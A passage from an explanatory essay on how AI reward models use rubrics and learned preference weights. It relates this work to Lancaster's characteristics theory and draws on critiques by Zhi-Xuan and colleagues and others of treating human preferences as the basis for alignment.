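The tests provide less evidence about unfamiliar tasks. The questions in the table all came from the same collection. GPQA-Diamond used a new format, multiple choice, but the researchers had selected training questions to match its subjects. The 7 per cent gain is therefore evidence that the training carries over to another kind of exam in the same fields, but it doesn't show whether the training would help in a field where nobody had written rubrics.

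One version used the same list of general criteria for every question, such as whether the answer was correct and concise. It did worse than the versions with a separate rubric for each question, because it missed what particular questions required. This result matters most for Lancaster's idea, because he hoped that a single list of characteristics would cover goods nobody had seen. The general list did apply to every question, but getting better results required a model to write a new list for each one.

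Research on rubrics has since grown quickly. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining rubrics with automatically checkable answers worked better than using either alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues that explicit criteria make it easier to understand what the training rewards. This clarity could help a designer spot a missing characteristic, but only if she already suspects it matters.

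Other researchers try to recover the list of characteristics from people's choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns pairwise comparisons into readable principles, which people can inspect for biases. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli, Min and Pierson, 2025) similarly learns interpretable descriptions of preference data. *From Weights to Words* (2026) is about putting what a preference model has inferred into ordinary language so that people can edit it.

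These attributes can come only from differences among the options people saw, like the book characteristics that economists have learned from descriptions and reviews. If people never compared an answer that revealed somebody's medical records with one that didn't, their comparisons contain no information about how much they mind that, and a principle about privacy would have to come from another source.

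### Where do the weights come from?

Lancaster took people's preferences over characteristics as given. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI researchers should not treat preferences of any kind as basic. They say people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a reward fitted to people's choices captures the preferences but leaves out the reasoning behind them.

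Suppose a woman always picks the shorter of two answers because she reads them on her phone. A reward model trained on her choices would give brevity a high weight. When she switches to a laptop, she may want more detail, even though nothing she values has changed. An assistant with information about her reason could have predicted this.

A weighted sum also assumes that people can compare everything they care about. Someone choosing between a career abroad and staying near her parents may have no rate at which she would trade one for the other, but a model fitted to her decision will still assign one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learned rewards suit only narrow tasks, where people are willing to make such trade-offs.

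They also question the usual formula for inferring preferences from choices, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. The formula has the same form as McFadden's logit, so two answers that differ only trivially in wording cause the same problem as the red and blue buses. They cite Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who pointed out an even more basic difficulty in 2018, that favoring simpler explanations can't rule out that a person is choosing whatever she likes least.

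Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an AI system to follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on, rather than match anyone's preferences. A medical assistant might have to mention a treatment's risks even to a patient who would rather not hear about them. Task-specific rubrics already move in this direction, although adding up the scores on their criteria brings back the exchange rates between them.

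Experiments on anchoring give this argument some support, but random anchors have turned out to have smaller effects than the early studies suggested. When a goal has to survive a change of ontology, one advantage of an agreed standard over a list of weights is that the people who agreed on it can meet again and decide what it means in a case they hadn't foreseen. Until they do, the agent has only the standard's wording, which may refer to things its new model doesn't contain.

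Even within one model of the world, people who share a value can disagree about what it requires. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give the example of a factory that pollutes a region and provides jobs there. One person defends it for the good of the community, and another opposes it for the same reason. An agent that knew exactly how much weight each person gave to the community would still not know whether to build the factory.
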